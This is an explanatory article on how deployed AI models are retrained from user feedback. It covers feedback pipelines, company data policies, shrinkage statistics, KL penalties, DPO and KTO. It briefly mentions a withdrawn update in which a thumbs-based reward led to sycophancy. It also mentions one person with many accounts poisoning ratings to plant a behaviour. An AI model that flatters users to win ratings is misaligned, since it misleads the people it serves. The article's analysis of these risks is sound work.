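# How Strongly a Deployed AI Model Should Adapt to Feedback from a Few Users

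## How user feedback reaches a deployed model

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants collect users' reactions and train their models further on some of those reactions. A reaction can be a click on a thumbs-down button, a heart emoji, or something the user never meant as a comment, such as keeping the code an assistant wrote. Because these models are already deployed, a change that starts with one person's click can alter the answers everyone else receives.

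### What training changes

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The function's adjustable numbers are called weights, and large models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, usually by tiny amounts, to make some continuations more probable and others less.

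A habit such as giving recipes in grams depends on many weights that also affect other behavior, so an adjustment aimed at recipes can also change answers about other topics. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* makes the related point that models identify general patterns in text rather than storing it like a database.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training, on much less data and for a narrower purpose, go by the name of fine-tuning. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes two such rounds for ChatGPT. The company starts with example answers that people or existing models wrote, and trains the model to produce answers like them. Then comes reinforcement learning, which relies on scores instead of examples. When the scores come from people's judgements, the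 method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes answers to a prompt.
2. A scoring system gives each answer a number.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question about pancakes in grams 95 times out of 100 and in cups the other 5. If the scores favour cups, a round of training might shift the split to 90 to 10 without anyone writing a rule about units. The cycle can only work with answers the model produces, so if the model never answers in cups, step 2 has no such answers to reward.

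People cannot score every answer in a training run, so companies usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta built from heart reactions in its Meta AI chatbot. The team assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart or 0 if not. The reward model learned from these examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. The team then had a much larger language model write four answers to each prompt and trained it on the selected one, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety as well as the one for hearts.

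User feedback is typically one of several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it scores, and notes that how it weights these scores relative to each other shapes the model's behavior.

### Who gives the feedback, and in what form

In the older form of RLHF, paid annotators compare answers according to written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that these annotators may not share everyday users' priorities, and give this as the reason to learn from users directly. The two groups also produce very different data. Annotators rate whatever the company assigns, so it can buy ten opinions on the same answer and knows who gave each one. Users rate only when they feel like it, which is seldom (about one message in a thousand received a heart at Meta), and anyone can take part, including people who want to do damage.

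The two sources can mix. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. A user's conversation can therefore help train a model based on a reviewer's opinion rather than the user's own.

User feedback is either explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a rating a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down. Implicit feedback is a sign of how satisfied the user is, inferred from behaviour such as keeping an edit or repeating a request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe training on users' responses to Composer, the model behind the code editor Cursor. Their measures include whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied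 follow-up message. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, since people produce it just by working, but someone has to guess what it means. A programmer may delete a good edit because the plan changed. Researchers also use the two terms differently. Han and colleagues call heart reactions implicit, but they are explicit by the definition above, because a user has to press and hold a message to leave one.

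### One thumbs-down, from click to release

Suppose an assistant with a million users answers recipe questions in metric units, and a few users press thumbs-down because they want cups and ounces. What should change, for whom, and by how much?

The company's first record of the problem is a log entry, which usually contains much more than the click. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the entire conversation attached to a rating may go into training. But the entry may well lack a reason for the rating. Unless the user types a comment, the log contains a recipe in grams and a thumbs-down, and it would look the same if the user had found the recipe bland.

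Next the company cleans the data. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. According to the consumer edition of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using the rating. This is good for privacy, but a company that wants to know whether five complaints about grams came from five people or one has to count the users before removing the link, or keep an anonymous tag for each user.

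Companies can also filter feedback for quality, though this seems hard to do well. Han and colleagues noticed that their heart data counted against the chatbot when it rightly refused a request, because people rarely send hearts to a refusal. Screening out such cases with a small safety classifier helped only marginally. In the end they did no major filtering and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the adversarial examples that remained.

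The rating then has to become a training signal. If the company uses a reward model, the thumbs-down is one labelled example among perhaps a million, and it slightly lowers the score that the reward model predicts for similar answers. The reward model also scores answers that no user rated, so a handful of complaints about recipes in grams might teach it to mark down grams, long ingredient lists, or whatever else those answers had in common. The company can instead skip the reward model and use the reaction itself as the score for the answer that provoked it. Jackson and colleagues describe something closer to this. They distil billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, which they use to calculate adjustments to all of the model's weights.

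Users who press nothing can also end up in the data. Meta labeled every sampled answer without a heart as 0, so an answer that annoyed a user got the same label as one the user liked but didn't heart.

Before release, the company tests the new version. In 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of check: standard test sets, hands-on trials by its own experts, safety tests, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those A/B tests included thumbs ratings among their measures. The same ratings can therefore serve as a reward in training and later as evidence that the training worked, so a flaw in what they measure can go unnoticed at both stages. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update within days after adding a reward based on thumbs data. In the recipe example, a change from grams to cups would probably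 pass all four checks unnoticed unless someone had written a test for units.

At release, the new weights replace the old ones and generate every recipe from then on. The time between releases varies widely. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly the first year, while Cursor can ship a new version of Composer every five hours. The person who wanted cups normally isn't told about any of this and can't tell whether the click contributed.

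### Where a change is kept

Most chatbots do not change their weights during a conversation. If a user types "cups, please", the next recipe comes in cups because the request is now part of the context, the text that the model processes before each answer. A new conversation starts without that request.

Many products add a memory, which is a store of notes about the user. The software might save "prefers US units" and insert it into the context of later conversations. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the user can usually read and delete the notes.

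A developer who changes a model's weights can choose how many users the change affects. One option is to adjust the main weights, which all users share. Another is to use an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be trained, swapped or deleted while the main model stays fixed. A company could keep an adapter for a single user or for everybody in an office. A shared update changes the model for every user, while a personal update affects only the user whose feedback caused it. The context and the memory hold personal updates, and the pipeline that the thumbs-down went through produces shared ones.

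Companies let users control these separately. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, memory and model training are different settings. Microsoft lets people opt out of training for its Copilot chatbot and keep personalisation on. A user can therefore get cups without contributing to the shared model, or contribute to it and still get grams.

### Which companies train on user feedback

Most large AI companies give themselves permission to use conversations to improve their models. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that do this. The companies' terms differ in ways that affect whose feedback is used. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced new terms for its coding assistant in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), effective April 24, 2026. Microsoft's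 *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of what its models can learn from. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last revised in October 2026, contains the terms for Gemini.

| Consumer product | Do ordinary conversations go into training? | Do ratings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | They may, with the entire conversation, even after an opt-out |
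| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it | They may, with the entire conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years |
| Google: Gemini | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | They may; with the setting off, feedback also brings in the last 24 hours of chats |
| GitHub: Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, along with suggestions the user accepted or modified, unless the user opts out |
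| Microsoft: Copilot app, versions before August 18, 2026 | Yes, for signed-in adults outside six excluded countries, unless the user opts out | Models can learn from them in aggregate |

Microsoft has separate privacy articles for the app version released on August 18, 2026. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the choice Anthropic now gives consumers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can train on a conversation that a user rates with a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out of training. If someone who has opted out gives ratings only when annoyed, the training data will include their complaints but none of their conversations that went well.

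Users who opt out can also lose features, which probably affects who does it. ChatGPT users who turn training off keep their chat history. In Gemini, turning off "Keep activity" stops future chats from appearing in the user's activity, and some connected apps stop working. Google also tied history to training in its search products until it announced on November 30, 2026 that it would separate the two (Smalley, 2026, *Google to stop blocking search history*).

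OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, and GitHub and Microsoft exclude organisational accounts. Ratings can again be an exception. According to the commercial edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, an employee who clicks a thumbs button may send the conversation to training, although the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn the buttons off. A business that contributes no data may still receive a model shaped by consumers' feedback.

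These documents permit companies to use feedback, but they are weak evidence of how much a company actually uses. Better evidence comes from the few cases where developers, such as OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, have described the training itself.

### Six questions in one complaint

The few users who want cups pose at least six separate problems, and a good solution to one can leave the others unsolved. For example, proof that 3% of users want cups would not justify giving cups to the other 97%. Updating the model only slightly after each rating offers little protection if one person can send a thousand ratings.

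- How much do a few thumbs-downs show about what the million users want, given that most people never press anything?
- Once the company has decided to respond, how far should training move the odds of an answer in grams?
- How much of that movement may come from one person, who might also be running several accounts?
- Does a thumbs-down measure what the company wants to improve, or only whether the answer pleased someone at that moment?
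- Should the change reach only the users who complained, everyone in countries that cook with cups, or all users?
- How soon should it go live, and how much testing should come first?

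## How much a handful of ratings can show

Suppose that 80% of the ratings on the assistant's answers are thumbs up, and the company has no reason to expect recipes in grams to do worse. Then the first five ratings on those recipes are all thumbs down. Taken alone, they put approval at 0%, which is implausible, but they are still some evidence and shouldn't be ignored. Statisticians handle this with shrinkage, which means they pull an estimate based on little data towards what they believed before, and pull it less as data accumulate.

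### A formula from insurance

Insurers face the same problem. An insurer setting a driver's premium may have three years of that driver's claims as well as the average claims of similar drivers, and it has to decide how much each should count. OpenActTexts' *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook, gives the standard solution, known as the credibility formula:

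new estimate = Z × observed + (1 − Z) × prior, where Z = n/(n + k)

Here "observed" is the average of the new data, "prior" is the earlier estimate, and n is the number of new observations. Z, which actuaries call credibility, is the weight on the new data. The constant k is the number of new observations needed for their average to count as much as the prior.

If k = 100 for the recipes, five thumbs-down out of five ratings give Z = 5/105, or 4.8%. Observed approval is 0%, so the new estimate is 95.2% of the prior 80%, which is 76%. If 500 people rate metric recipes and all press thumbs-down, Z rises to 500/600, or 83%, and the estimate falls to 13%. An estimate of 76% would hardly justify dropping grams, but 13% probably would, though the company would still want to know how many users would approve of cups.

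American actuaries were already using a formula of this kind, with good results, when the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave it a general justification. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, Bühlmann looked for the straight-line rule with the smallest expected squared error and arrived at n/(n + k). The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, but it does assume that each policyholder's risk stays the same over time. The equivalent assumption for an AI product is that users' opinions do not change.

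### What k means and where it comes from

Bühlmann's k is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) within groups divided by the variance between them. For the assistant, a group could be all the ratings on one of its habits, such as using metric units or opening with a summary. When users disagree a lot about each habit, k is large because a single rating is weak evidence of the habit's popularity. Large differences in popularity between habits make k small, because the overall average is then a poor guide to any one of them.

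With average approval of 80%, k = 100 means the company believes that the habits' true approval rates have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so most fall between roughly 72% and 88%. If the standard deviation were just under 13 points, k would be 9, and the same five thumbs-down would cut the estimate to 51%. With so few ratings, the estimate depends more on k than on the ratings.

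Bühlmann noted that nobody had yet worked out how to estimate the two variances from data. Actuaries have since done so, and an AI company could use their method. Suppose it has 50 ratings on each of 200 habits. It measures how much the ratings of a single habit vary, on average, and how much the 200 approval rates differ from one another. The second figure overstates the true differences between habits, because with only 50 ratings each, even equally popular habits would show different approval rates by luck. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 6.9 points and luck alone would produce 5.6, the true variance between habits is 6.9² − 5.6², or about 16. That gives the standard deviation of 4 points and a k of about 100.

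The subtraction sometimes gives a negative variance, which is impossible, so k cannot be estimated from the data. In one OpenActTexts exercise, one policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims in three successive years and another has 3, 0 and 3, and the estimated variance between them is −0.5. Actuaries sometimes choose k by judgement instead, knowing that a smaller k makes the estimate more responsive and a larger one makes it more stable. A company launching a new assistant would have few ratings on anything, so it would also have to choose k by judgement.

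For yes-or-no data such as thumbs there is a more intuitive way to think about k. In the beta-binomial model, each habit has an unknown approval rate, each rating is a draw at that rate, and a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, describes the plausible rates before any ratings arrive. After x thumbs up in n ratings, the best estimate is (a + x)/(a + b + n). This matches the credibility formula exactly, with k = a + b. The prior therefore acts like imaginary earlier ratings, in this case 80 thumbs up and 20 thumbs-down. Add five real thumbs-down and approval is 80 out of 105, or 76% again. (Training has a rough counterpart to k in the KL coefficient β, which penalises movement away from the existing model.)

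### Testing shrinkage on baseball players

Baseball makes a convenient test, since a player's later results show how good an early estimate was. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats (official turns at bat) of the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. They used the James-Stein estimator, a shrinkage rule from 1961 that works out Z from the spread of the data, so nobody has to choose k. In the version they used:

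Z = 1 − (N − 3)/V

N is the number of players, and V is the sum of the squared distances of their scores from the group average, on a scale where luck alone gives each score a variance of 1. For 18 players, luck alone would make V about 17. V was actually about 19, so most of the differences between the players looked like luck. Z came out at 0.209, which corresponds to a k of about 170 at-bats.

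Efron and Morris therefore kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from the average. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 with the raw averages to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was an exceptional hitter. Clemente hit .400 at first and .346 over the rest of the season, but the formula predicted .290. James-Stein reduces the total error across all players but can make the estimate for an unusual player much worse. It would likewise overrate a habit that users hate if most of the assistant's other habits were popular. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move from the player's own data. A loose limit raised Clemente's prediction to .334 and improved the predictions overall. A tighter limit raised it to .351, close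 to his actual .346, but gave up some of the overall gain.

*In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) reports a larger test, with 567 batters from the 2005 season. Using each player's first-half average to predict his second-half average did worse than predicting the overall mean of .240 for everyone. The best shrinkage method had about 40% less squared error than the overall mean.

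Brown's data also show that a wrong prior can harm predictions. Pitchers, whose main job is not batting, averaged .153 in the first half, against .255 for everyone else, so pulling a pitcher's estimate towards the overall mean of .240 makes it worse. Predictions improved greatly when Brown used a separate mean for each group. With only one month of data, the group mean was the best predictor, and individual records added nothing useful. One method partly detected the pitchers without labels, because it did not pull very low averages strongly towards the overall mean.

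The recipe example could easily have a prior problem of this kind. Suppose only 40% of American users approve of recipes in grams, while the company's prior of 80% comes from users worldwide. With k = 100, the estimate after 50 representative ratings from Americans would still average 67%. After 1,000 it would average 44%, so enough honest data eventually corrects a bad prior. But a handful does not, and a handful is exactly when the prior matters most. A separate prior for American users would help much sooner, as long as the company has enough ratings from them to estimate it. (A company can apply the same logic to one person, by shrinking that user's ratings towards the average of similar users.)

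### How many ratings are enough

The number of ratings a company needs depends on how one-sided opinion is. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers. If the true share preferring one side differs from 50% by δ, a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgements for a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving δ quadruples that number. If 56% of users prefer cups, the company needs about 731 judgements.

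Strong preferences are much easier to detect, and a few dozen users can be enough. Lee analysed Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgements, the median margin was 32 points, and 26 judgements would be enough to detect a preference that strong. Preferences in coding look harder to detect, because 41% of the comparisons on a similar site for code had margins of 10 points or less. In those cases, a small sample that shows no clear preference is weak evidence that users have none.

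Lee's figures are best cases, because they assume that the judgements are independent. Ratings from the same person usually aren't. Someone who dislikes grams will dislike them on Tuesday too, so that person's second thumbs-down adds less than a stranger's would. Researchers who survey patients within clinics or students within classes have the same problem, and they correct for it with the effective sample size, the number of independent ratings that would carry as much information:

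effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of ratings, m is the number per user, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same user. ρ is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users, as *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains for medical trials. The effective sample size is n when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of users when ρ is 1, because each user is then repeating a single opinion.

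Suppose 10 users give 100 ratings each and ρ is 0.3. The 1,000 ratings carry as much information as 1,000/30.7, or about 33, independent ones. More ratings from the same users would barely help, because the effective sample size with 10 users cannot exceed 10/0.3, which is also about 33. As an approximation, the company can use 33 in place of n in the credibility formula, which lowers Z from 91% to 25%. If all 1,000 ratings are thumbs-down, the approval estimate is then 60% instead of 7%.

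A ρ of 0.3 is high for studies that group different people together. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most measured values lie between 0 and 0.20. But repeated ratings from one person probably resemble each other more than ratings from two classmates do. Even a tiny correlation matters when each user gives many ratings. With ρ at 0.01, the 1,000 ratings from 10 users carry about as much information as 500 independent ones.

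*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a case in which many ratings from a few people proved almost nothing. Three people each rated the output of eight systems on 290 items, giving 6,960 ratings. An analysis that treated the ratings as independent found differences between the systems that chance would produce less than once in 10^16 tries. But the three raters used the scale very differently, with average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, and they favoured different systems. When the analysis instead treated the raters as a sample from a wider population, the differences were no larger than chance would explain (p = 0.76).

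A company that replaces users with AI raters still has few independent ratings if it keeps asking the same model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated judgements from one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. For the most consistent model, going from ten judgements to twenty raised the effective number of independent judgements from 1.116 to 1.123.

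A company can correct for repeated ratings only if its data still show which ones came from the same person.

### Whether old ratings should keep counting

So far, a rating from last year counts as much as one from this morning. To see how that could change, it helps to rewrite the average as a running update:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (new rating − old estimate)

A thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. If the step for the nth rating is 1/n, the result is the ordinary average of all ratings so far. If the step is 1/(n + k) and the starting point is the prior, the result is the credibility estimate. In both cases the steps get smaller, because each new rating is a smaller part of the total evidence.

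The alternative is a constant step, such as 0.1. Each new rating then gets a tenth of the weight, and the weight of every older rating shrinks by a tenth. The two rules react very differently to the same complaints, starting from an estimate of 80%:

| Ratings received | Estimate with step 1/(n + 100) | Estimate with constant step 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thumbs-down | 79% | 72% |
| 5 thumbs-down | 76% | 47% |
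| 60 thumbs-down | 50% | 0.1% |
| 500 thumbs-down | 13% | 0% |
| 10,000 with 80% approval, then 5 thumbs-down | 80% | about 47% |

The last row shows the main weakness of a constant step, which is that ten thousand earlier ratings do almost nothing to limit the effect of the next five. In a million ratings with steady 80% approval, runs of five or more thumbs-down occur about 250 times by chance, and each would cut the estimate by about 40%.

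With a constant step of 0.1, the latest rating has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, then 0.081, and so on. An average with these weights is as noisy as a plain average of (2 − step)/step ratings, which is 19 for this step. If true approval is 80%, the estimate will keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 9 points, however many ratings arrive.

The mathematics of when such updates settle down goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They wanted to find the setting at which a noisy experiment gives a desired average result, and they showed how to choose successive settings that home in on it. The conditions on step sizes that now carry their names are:

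- The steps must add up to infinity. Otherwise an estimate that starts far from the truth may never get there.
- The squares of the steps must add up to a finite number. Otherwise the noise never dies away.

Steps of 1/n and 1/(n + k) meet both conditions. A constant step meets only the first, while steps of 1/n² meet only the second. The 1/n² steps add up to about 1.64, so the estimate can get stuck partway.

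An estimate of what users want should settle only if what they want stays the same. Users' wishes change, new people join, and a change elsewhere in the model can make a once-popular habit annoying. An average over three years of ratings would then be a very precise estimate of a mixture of past opinions. Because older ratings become less relevant when opinion changes, the company should then move its estimate by more than 1/n of the gap between it and the nth rating.

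The Kalman gain, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, gives the right size for those steps when the truth drifts at random. It depends on three variances:

- P, the uncertainty of the current estimate
- r, the noise in a single rating
- q, the amount by which true approval typically changes between one rating and the next

The step is P/(P + r), so the estimate moves more when it is uncertain and less when the rating is noisy. After each rating, P falls to (1 − step) × P because the company has learned something, then rises by q because opinion may have changed. If q is zero, P keeps falling and the step for the nth rating is exactly 1/(n + k), where k is r divided by the initial P. If q is above zero, P eventually stops falling and the step settles at the value where step²/(1 − step) = q/r.

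This makes it possible to check whether a constant step is sensible. At 80% approval, r is 0.16, so a step of 0.1 is right only if true approval typically moves about 4 points between one rating and the next. That seems far too fast for opinions about grams. If approval instead drifts by about 3 points a day, a product with 10 ratings a day should use a step of about 0.025, which averages over about 80 ratings. A product with 1,000 ratings a day should use about 0.0025, which averages over about 800. The busier product should react less to each rating, but it can still follow changes faster because it receives 800 ratings in less than a day.

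Larger steps can sometimes help even when nothing drifts. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver found that a learner that kept following recent signals did better than one that converged to a fixed solution, both in a small artificial problem and in computer Go. Recent signals may carry information about the current situation, such as the stage of a game. It is less clear that the last 19 ratings from a million users, who are all asking about different things, describe a common situation.

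### Errors that more ratings do not fix

Credibility theory assumes that the ratings are honest. Starting from an 80% prior with k = 100, 60 thumbs-down in a row lower the estimate to 50%, whether they come from 60 unhappy cooks or from one person with 60 accounts. The correction for repeated ratings does not catch this, since each account has rated only once. If the company raised k to 1,000, an attacker would need 600 accounts, but 600 honest users would also have to complain before the estimate fell as far. Because shrinkage slows honest users and attackers equally, defending against poisoned feedback, which people give to plant a behaviour, requires other methods.

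The theory also assumes that the errors in ratings average out. They do when the causes vary from user to user, as when one clicks the wrong button and another is in an unusually good mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that an error in the same direction across many raters survives averaging, even if each person rates independently. Their example, which they present as a hypothesis to test, is paid annotators whose judgement shifts under sustained stress. There is little direct evidence about stress among people who rank answers, but the statistical point does not depend on it. If some shared influence lowers everyone's ratings by 10 points, going from 100 ratings to 10,000 cuts the random error from 4 points to 0.4 but leaves the 10-point error unchanged.

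For a deployed chatbot, the largest shared error may come from which users choose to rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a million readers recipes in grams, and 800,000 are satisfied and 200,000 are not. If one in 1,000 satisfied readers presses thumbs up and one in 50 dissatisfied readers presses thumbs down, the company receives 800 thumbs up and 4,000 thumbs down. Measured approval is 17%, while true approval is 80%. More data makes this worse, because Z, the weight given to the ratings, approaches 100% and the estimate moves closer to 17%. With only five ratings, shrinkage would have kept the estimate near the company's prior.

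The formula's output doesn't show when this happens, but the company can check for it. If the 80% prior and k = 100 were right, and the five people who rated metric recipes were a random sample of readers, the chance of five thumbs-down out of five would be about 1 in 2,200. A company that tracks thousands of habits should expect a run like that now and then. If it tracks only a few dozen, the run suggests that the prior is wrong or that the raters are unusual. With 500 out of 500, at least one of the assumptions is almost certainly wrong, and the company should find out which before relying on the estimate of 13%.

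Shrinkage also cannot help if a thumbs up measures the wrong thing, such as flattery, because it then gives a more accurate estimate of something the company should not aim for. It is a poor guide to rare but serious reports. A single credible report that the assistant recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine deserves investigation, even though one rating would barely move an average.

The company can remedy the bias from who chooses to rate with fairly little effort, by showing a short question to randomly chosen readers and following up with those who don't answer. If nearly all of them reply, 100 answers would estimate approval with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, whereas the 4,800 volunteered ratings above were off by 63 points.

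## How far one update moves the model

An estimate that most users want cups is not enough to determine how often the next version of the assistant should use them. Training turns the estimate into new weights, and how far it moves the model depends on settings that engineers choose. Most of these settings do not automatically depend on how many people gave ratings.

### The settings

Training adjusts the weights in steps, each based on the average score across a batch of examples. These settings do most to determine how far the model ends up from its starting point:

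- The learning rate scales every change to the weights.
- The batch size is the number of examples in one step. One thumbs-down in a batch of 128 makes up 1/128 of the average, and in a very large batch, such as Cursor's, it makes up far less.
- The number of steps depends partly on the number of passes through the data. Three passes over the same 20 ratings move the model further than one pass, without adding any evidence.
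- Clipping limits how much a token's probability can usefully change in one round of training.
- Reward weights say how much each reward counts when there are several, as there were when OpenAI added its thumbs reward.
- The KL coefficient, β, says how heavily training penalises distance from the old model.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, uses clipping to slow the model's changes. Clipping doesn't limit how far the model eventually moves. PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability at the start of the round, and gives no credit for moving beyond a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 times the old value. If the assistant chooses cups 5% of the time, PPO gives no credit in that round for going above 6%. But the next round starts from 6%, and the rate could reach 31% after ten rounds.

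### KL divergence and the penalty on it

To measure how far a model has moved, engineers compare its answer probabilities with those of the reference model, the version before the update. For a prompt x, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the updated model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If cups go from 5% to 28%, KL is 0.28 × log(0.28/0.05) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.95), or about 0.28 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

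RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times this distance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best possible model would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even if the scores were perfect. With it, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

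where r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is often written π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). Training can't change Z, so the objective is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens only when the model equals π*.

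Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the updated model is the posterior.

Now suppose the assistant gives cups 5% of the time and grams 95%, and the reward for cups is one unit higher. In the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use to convert choices into scores, one unit means that 73% of people would choose cups. The formula multiplies the odds of cups, which start at 1 to 19, by exp(1/β):

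| β | New probability of cups | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8% | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.99 |

At β = 0.1, if 73% of users prefer cups, the model uses cups in 99.9% of recipes, so the 27% who prefer grams almost never get them. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Reward weights work the same way if the company adds its rewards together. At β = 0.1, giving the cups reward a weight of 0.1 would raise the share of recipes that use cups to 12.5%, and a weight of 0.3 would raise it to 51%.

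### Why 20 ratings can count as much as 20 million

That calculation doesn't include the number of ratings. In an ordinary Bayesian update, each observation adds evidence, so 20 million observations count for far more than 20. Here the exponent contains a single reward, either an average or a prediction, which can be one unit whether there are 20 ratings or 20 million. Unless β or the reward estimate reflects the sample size, 20 ratings can move the model as far as 20 million can.

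In the Bayesian reading, the penalty strength β determines how far the reward moves the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings like β.

One simple fix is to shrink the reward before training. With k = 100, a prior of no difference between cups and grams, and 20 ratings, shrinkage would reduce the one-unit advantage to a sixth of a unit. At β = 0.5, the probability of cups would then rise from 5% to about 7% instead of 28%. With 20 million ratings, the shrinkage would be negligible and the probability would reach 28%.

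A reward model may provide some shrinkage by accident. If it is trained in one pass through a million examples, 20 complaints about grams may hardly change its scores. But the amount of shrinkage depends on the reward model's learning rate and the rest of the data, so there is no reason to expect it to match the strength of the evidence.

### Learning directly from ratings

Some methods skip the separate reward model, and β has a slightly different job in each. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for π* and turn it around. If the best model follows from the reward, then any model implies a reward, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore trains the language model itself on pairs of answers, using the loss

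−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

Here y_w is the answer a person preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Each step makes y_w more likely and y_l less likely. The step is larger when the implied reward is currently higher for y_l than for y_w.

DPO's optimum also doesn't depend on sample size. If a share p of the raters choose cups, the loss is lowest when the odds of cups are multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 0.5 and p = 70%, the probability of cups rises from 5% to 22%, whether 14 people out of 20 chose them or 14 million out of 20 million.

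When the raters are unanimous, the factor is infinite. The loss keeps falling as cups approach 100%, so β no longer sets a stopping point. Small samples are the most likely to be unanimous, so they can produce the most extreme targets. If 70% of users prefer cups, five independent raters will all choose cups about 17% of the time, but 100 raters practically never will.

Users rarely compare two answers, so DPO is an awkward fit for thumbs data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for single ratings. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For each rated answer, its loss is

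λ × (1 − σ(s × β × (log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z)))

where s is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, λ is the weight of that kind of rating, and z is an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. With a larger β, the loss flattens out sooner, after which the rating has little further effect. Ratings that the current model makes look extremely surprising also have little effect. This protects against some misclicks, but it can cause training to ignore unusual feedback that is correct.

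Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest β = 0.1 as a default, and values up to 0.5 for a model that already performs well, as a deployed assistant normally would. They also recommend weighting the rarer kind of rating more heavily, so that all the thumbs up together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as all the thumbs down. With 10 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, each thumbs up would get 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs down. In one test, they threw away 90% of the positive examples, reweighted the rest, and still did better than DPO. Reweighting can therefore help a company with lopsided data, but if only a few people gave the 10 thumbs up in the example above, it also multiplies their influence.

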